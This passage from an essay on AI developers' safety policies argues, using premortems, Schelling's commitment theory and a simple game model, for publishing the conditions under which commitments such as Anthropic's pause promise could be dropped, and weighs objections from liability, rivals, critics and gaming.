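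Hindsight bias is a reason to distrust this apparently impressive record of foresight. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event, and counts more than 800 scholarly papers on it. Anyone who compiles such a table in 2026 already knows what happened and will look for hints that fit.

A real team in 2023 would have written a longer and messier list, with about 18 entries if it had matched the game developers, and could not have known which would matter. Some entries would have sounded as plausible as the six above. For example, the best researchers might leave for a rival during a pause, or investors might force out the executives who ordered it. Neither failure could occur until the company paused under the policy, so nobody knows whether those worries were sound.

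A failure can also be foreseeable without being likely. In September 2023, the White House had just collected pledges from fifteen companies, which were meant to last until regulation arrived. It was reasonable then to expect a strong federal law within three years, though none passed.

This objection applies least to METR's warnings, because METR wrote them down at the time. The warnings also suggest that a lack of foresight wasn't the main problem. METR had published its exit clause that same month, but Anthropic still kept an unconditional power to amend its policy, which it eventually used. Like the game developers who knew their designs were too complicated, Anthropic had the warning and left its plan largely unchanged.

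Developers could learn more from their next premortem by giving each imagined failure a date and a probability, and having someone outside the project keep the list until those dates pass. If a team gives ten unrelated failures a 20% chance each, about two should happen. If seven do, the team is far too optimistic, and its other estimates deserve less trust.

Governments, by contrast, usually seem to keep premortems private. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran premortems on government strategy in a trusted group, without a written record. They feared leaks, and also that participants would use the exercise to water a strategy down. A group that keeps no record can still improve the strategy, but nobody can check later how well its members predicted failure.

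### Failures that people leave out

Premortems have an important side effect for companies judging their own promises. Gandhi found that people who imagined failing tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more than things within it, such as their own skill and effort. This tendency was especially clear when they were compared with people who had imagined succeeding.

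The participants were individuals predicting sports results and setting personal goals, so the finding may not carry over to companies. But Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment fit this pattern. It cited competitors, politics, inconclusive tests and unattainable safeguards. These reasons may all be true, though a company that would have dropped the promise anyway could have given the same list. The list did not include the pressure inside the company to conclude that its models weren't dangerous, which Karnofsky described when writing about his own experience.

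An ordinary premortem may not bring out failures caused by the company's own leaders. Klein's procedure makes it easier to criticise a plan, but the project manager reads out the first reason and decides afterwards what to do with the list. Employees might be more willing to blame a broken promise on a competitor than on the chief executive.

It could help to hold a second round in which people may name only causes within the organisation's control, and to include outsiders, who have less to lose by being blunt. AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which participants play governments and companies and follow the incentives of their roles, which makes it harder for anyone to behave well without a reason. A developer could test a pause commitment in the same way, by having someone play its finance director in the month before a stock market listing.

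## Reasons for not publishing failure conditions, and the replies

A developer that has run a good premortem has a list of ways its promise could fail, and must decide whether to share it. There are six main reasons to keep the list private. People in the field have written about four of them. The other two, about legal liability and political campaigns, are inferences from companies' and campaigners' incentives.

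### A promise with a visible exit

The most obvious reason not to publish failure conditions is that a promise with a way out is less binding than one without. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes people who want companies to make their commitments as rigid as possible, because they think flexible policies leave "more room for motivated reasoning". Karnofsky led the effort to make Anthropic's policy more flexible, but he calls this view fair as far as it goes.

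The theory behind it comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he explained how people can gain by giving up options, because doing so changes what others do. In one example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that this is his limit, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, she should accept.

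The bet works because it is large enough. At a price just above $16,000, the buyer would gain almost $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. If the bet were only $1,000, he would still come out ahead at a price of $18,000, and a seller who knew this would hold out for more. Giving up an option changes what others do only if they know about it and breaking the promise would leave you worse off than keeping it.

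It isn't clear that AI companies meet this condition. Anthropic took a lot of criticism for withdrawing its pause commitment in February 2026, but its third-quarter revenue was still $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million for violating a published framework is about eight minutes of revenue. A company that breaks a commitment may also lose staff and the trust of regulators, which could cost much more than the fine, but nobody has measured this.

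### When an exemption costs nothing

A small model shows when a published exit would weaken a pause commitment. Suppose a developer has found a danger that its promise covers. With probability 0.6 its rivals are cautious, and pausing costs it 2. With probability 0.4 they are reckless, and pausing costs it 10 because they will overtake it. Breaking the promise costs 5. (The numbers are illustrative, and the units don't matter.)

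If the promise to pause is unconditional, the developer keeps it when rivals are cautious, because the loss from pausing is then 2 and the loss from breaking the promise is 5. It breaks the promise when rivals are reckless, because the loss from pausing rises to 10. Rivals are cautious 60% of the time, so the developer pauses 60% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. If the promise exempts the case of reckless rivals, the developer pauses just as often but never breaks its word, and its expected loss is only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

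The result depends on the cost of breaking the promise.

| Cost of breaking the promise | Unconditional promise | Promise that exempts reckless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never pauses, always breaks its word | Never pauses, breaks its word 60% of the time |
| 5 | Pauses 60% of the time, breaks its word 40% | Pauses 60% of the time, never breaks its word |
| 12 | Always pauses | Pauses 60% of the time, never breaks its word |

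In the bottom row, the exemption does reduce safety, because without it the developer would have paused even when its rivals were reckless. How much it reduces safety is debatable. METR feared that a developer pausing alone would do nothing about the risk from everyone else, although the pause would still prevent accidents with the developer's own model.

If companies are in the middle row, as I suspect most are, hiding the exit mainly misleads the people who rely on the promise. One critic who replied to Karnofsky's post had long argued that Anthropic couldn't protect its models from state-backed thieves. People who wanted the US to stay ahead of China would tell him that Anthropic had committed to protecting them, so it was presumably possible. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how unlikely it was. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates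 a harm the model leaves out.

### Who decides that a rival is reckless

The model also assumes that the developer uses the exemption honestly. In practice, the developer judges its rivals itself, and when they are cautious it can save 2 by claiming that they aren't. Suppose a false claim costs 5 if outsiders expose it and nothing if they don't. The developer then gains by lying whenever the chance of exposure is below

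2 ÷ 5 = 0.4

or 40%. Below that level it never pauses at all, whereas under the unconditional promise it would still have paused 60% of the time.

The exemption does extra harm only when the developer knows that its rivals are not reckless. A developer that sincerely but wrongly thinks they are reckless will expect to lose 10 by pausing, so it would have broken the unconditional promise too.

A 40% chance of exposure is hard to achieve while companies keep their unreleased models and many of their safeguards secret. The developer could make exposure more likely by tying the exemption to something outsiders can see, such as a rival's public release of a model that has crossed a stated threshold on a public test.

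### Giving rivals an excuse

If the developer with the best reputation for safety publishes a plan for what it will do when others abandon caution, a rival that had been willing to hold back may decide to move first. The forecast would then help to bring about what it predicts. Karnofsky takes up a version of this worry in his post, where he answers the question of whether Anthropic was signalling that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. (In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do.)

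He replies that the industry doesn't currently fit that description. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so they weren't waiting for reassurance that it would hold back. He declines to name them, which makes his claim hard to check.

The wording of a failure condition can affect how rivals respond to it. A rival may take a forecast such as "We expect our competitors to cut corners" as permission to do so. "We will pause for as long as the other leading developers do" is an offer, because a rival that wants the leader to hold back can get that by holding back too. Under an unconditional promise, the leader would pause whatever the rival did. Karnofsky observes that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that is ahead has the best chance of making such an offer work.

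In the model, the chance that rivals are cautious stays at 0.6 whatever the developer writes. If the offer raised that chance to 0.7, the developer would pause 70% of the time. If rivals instead used the exemption as an excuse and the chance fell to 0.5, the developer would pause half the time. Nobody knows which effect is larger. It probably depends on whether rivals want a slowdown, as several of their chief executives said in September 2026 that they did.

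### Lawyers and investors

Publishing a failure condition could expose a developer to lawsuits. This argument is an inference, but a company's lawyers would easily see it. Suppose a developer writes that it will stop relying on a safeguard once skilled testers can get past it in under ten hours. Testers then do it in eight, the company keeps the model on sale, and someone gets hurt. The victim's lawyers have a document showing that the company knew when it should stop relying on the safeguard. Shareholders might also sue if they thought the company had misled them about the safeguard. A cautious legal department would remove the number, and perhaps the whole sentence, before publication.

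However, a company selling shares to the American public has to disclose what could go wrong. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October 2026 prospectus to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. It also said that it couldn't guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, and that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. A premortem on its safety policy would identify the same failures, and Anthropic disclosed them in a legal document to investors who might later sue it.

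This is only a partial answer. A long list of risks is normal when a company goes public, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warnings are also too general for investors to learn what would count as a failure of the safeguards or what Anthropic would do next. Such warnings protect the company whatever happens, but people could hold a specific trigger against it. Fear of liability is therefore a decent reason to hesitate over exact numbers, but a poor reason for a safety policy to include less about failure than the company's prospectus.

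thezvi also takes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but won't slow the pace of development unless the rest of the industry does. That goes a little too far, since the same document disclosed a delay to Anthropic's next model. Still, if investors can learn that the company's restraint depends on its competitors, it is hard to see what legal danger there is in telling everyone else.

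### Critics and the company that writes the most

In a 2023 comment on Paul Christiano's essay *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, METR founder Beth Barnes feared that critics would accidentally teach companies "to say and do as little as possible about safety". A company that publishes a detailed policy gives critics much more to attack than one that publishes nothing.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time its models reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, its policy contained only broad capability thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported this, which it could not have done if Anthropic had never promised to define the next level.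 Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

There is some evidence that criticism like this discourages ambitious promises. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had shared the view that loosening a commitment is dishonourable.

Barnes proposed that anyone who criticises a particular company's policy should also name the prominent companies that have no policy, and say that having none is worse. Most prominent developers now have a policy, so the rule needs updating. For example, someone who complains about a gap in Anthropic's changelog could mention that xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions. Scorecards such as SaferAI's apply the same principle automatically, because a company scores zero on any topic it doesn't address.

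I think Barnes's worry is a better argument against making detailed promises than against stating how they could end. Obsolete complained that Anthropic had dropped a specific promise without flagging the change in its main version history, though the outlet added after publication that a marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss the change. If Anthropic had written in 2023 that it might replace this promise once it understood the higher levels better, and that it would announce any replacement, Obsolete would have had much less to report.

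Critics can also supply some failure conditions. Barnes said she would especially welcome criticism identifying dangers likely to arise before a model reached the tested capability, abilities the tests would miss, or gaps between tests long enough for a model to pass the limit unnoticed. A developer that prefers not to publish its own list could at least publish answers to such criticism.

### Triggers that people can game

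Once a company has published an exact trigger, people can work around it. Karnofsky warns that staff who find a required safeguard unreasonable may try hard to meet the letter of the requirement and neglect its purpose. If reaching a trigger would be burdensome, the company also has a reason not to admit that a model has reached it. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's arguments for the 2026 rewrite.

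Much depends on how well the drafters write the trigger. Barnes's group helped draft the testing rules for Anthropic's original ASL-3 threshold, and she thought the details were important. A model passed a task even if it succeeded only 10% of the time. Testers had to spend about $1,000 on computing power for each task, give the model good supporting software and train it on similar tasks first. These rules made it harder to get a reassuring result from half-hearted testing. Christiano thought the threshold was more than 90% likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and Barnes broadly agreed.

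A vague trigger is no harder to game than a specific one, because the company can decide afterwards what it meant. The better remedy is to have someone other than the company decide whether the trigger has been met.

Karnofsky's deeper objection is that some conditions are too hard to specify. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. But he has very little confidence that he could turn them into conditions a company should bind itself to, because so much depends on the political situation and on who would find the evidence convincing. A critic asked him to publish the document anyway, and Karnofsky says he may adapt it into a public piece.

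He could publish his conditions as his opinion rather than as company policy. Meeting them would not trigger anything automatically, so there would be little point in gaming them. But if they were met and Anthropic carried on, people could ask why.

### Campaigns that plan for defeat

The campaign argument is also a reconstruction. If an organisation lobbying for a strict AI law publishes its plans for losing, its donors and volunteers may conclude that the leaders don't expect to win and become discouraged. Its opponents learn what it would settle for and can simply wait. Similarly, exit terms in a treaty can make leaving seem normal before anyone has joined.

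The closest documented dispute is also in the comments on Christiano's essay. He wrote that a long, well-enforced global pause could reduce the risk significantly further than the policies he was recommending. Commenters disagreed about how prominently to say so. One thought that making scientists endorse the most extreme policy because it would work in theory hurts their cause, and compared it to making climate scientists call for the end of capitalism. Another replied that people who think a pause would be harmful should oppose it, but those who merely think it unlikely shouldn't keep quiet about it, because influential people who never hear that a pause would be the ideal solution are less likely to bring one about.

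The reply also applies to fallback plans. A campaign can say what it wants in one sentence and what it will do if that fails in the next. Another commenter doubted that the general public would follow that much nuance. This is a fair concern about slogans, but legislators and their staff can understand both the goal and the fallback.

Opponents also have a reason to wait only if they prefer the fallback. If a campaign for a federal law announces that it will otherwise pursue separate laws in thirty states, companies that want to avoid thirty sets of rules have a reason to settle.

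An honest account of how a voluntary promise could fail can help the case for a law. Karnofsky thought regulators might respond to Anthropic's rewrite by dismissing companies' safety statements as empty. But he thought they might also conclude that Anthropic can't keep the risk low without regulation, and that they shouldn't leave the matter to companies. He considers both conclusions mostly true.

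### Telling auditors, giving notice and reporting exits

A developer that doesn't want to publish its failure plans in full could show them in confidence to an auditor or its board. Anthropic already does something similar with its redacted Risk Reports, which it wants outsiders to review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has separate sections on choosing the reviewers and giving them access.

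Karnofsky is enthusiastic about outside review but worries that an unreasonable reviewer could do real damage, because people would trust its verdict and the company couldn't easily argue back without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees are potential donors to the non-profits best qualified for the work.

Showing the plan only to the board wouldn't achieve much. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders collectively hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with the employees can overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. The people most likely to want a different plan could therefore replace it without anyone outside noticing. An auditor could prevent this by keeping a dated copy. If the company later abandoned a promise, the auditor would say publicly whether the plan had listed the company's reason.

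By Schelling's reasoning, though, a secret condition can't influence rivals, because they don't know about it. If the developer hopes that its offer to pause will make others more careful, it has to publish the offer.

Advance notice would help with promises that are already public. The developer would announce that it intended to use an exit, then keep its promise for a fixed period. Suppose that in the model, a developer that pauses for a year among reckless rivals loses 10, spread evenly over the months. It would then lose 2.5 during three months' notice, which is less than the 5 it would lose by breaking the promise, so it would serve out the notice. The same holds for any notice period shorter than six months. The pause would last a few months longer than under an immediate exemption, and governments and competitors would have time to respond.

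The notice period would have to cover amendments too, or the developer could avoid it by rewriting the promise. Karnofsky pushed for Anthropic's rewrite for about a year before it took effect, so three months' public warning would have been feasible. An emergency might not allow that much time, so the policy could let an outside auditor shorten the period.

The developer could also commit to automatic disclosure whenever it uses an exit. METR's proposed clause and OpenAI's competitor clause both require some form of announcement, but they rely on the company to admit that it is using the clause. The developer could instead state every three months whether it had used any exit. People would notice a missing statement, and a false one would be a serious risk for a company with public shareholders. This would raise the chance of exposure towards the 40% needed to keep the developer honest in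 the model.

People seem to act somewhat differently when they have to explain their decisions. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky noticed that when colleagues considered changing a safeguard, someone would often point out that they would have to justify the change in the next update. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk without forbidding them. This is one insider's impression, but the measure takes very little effort to try.
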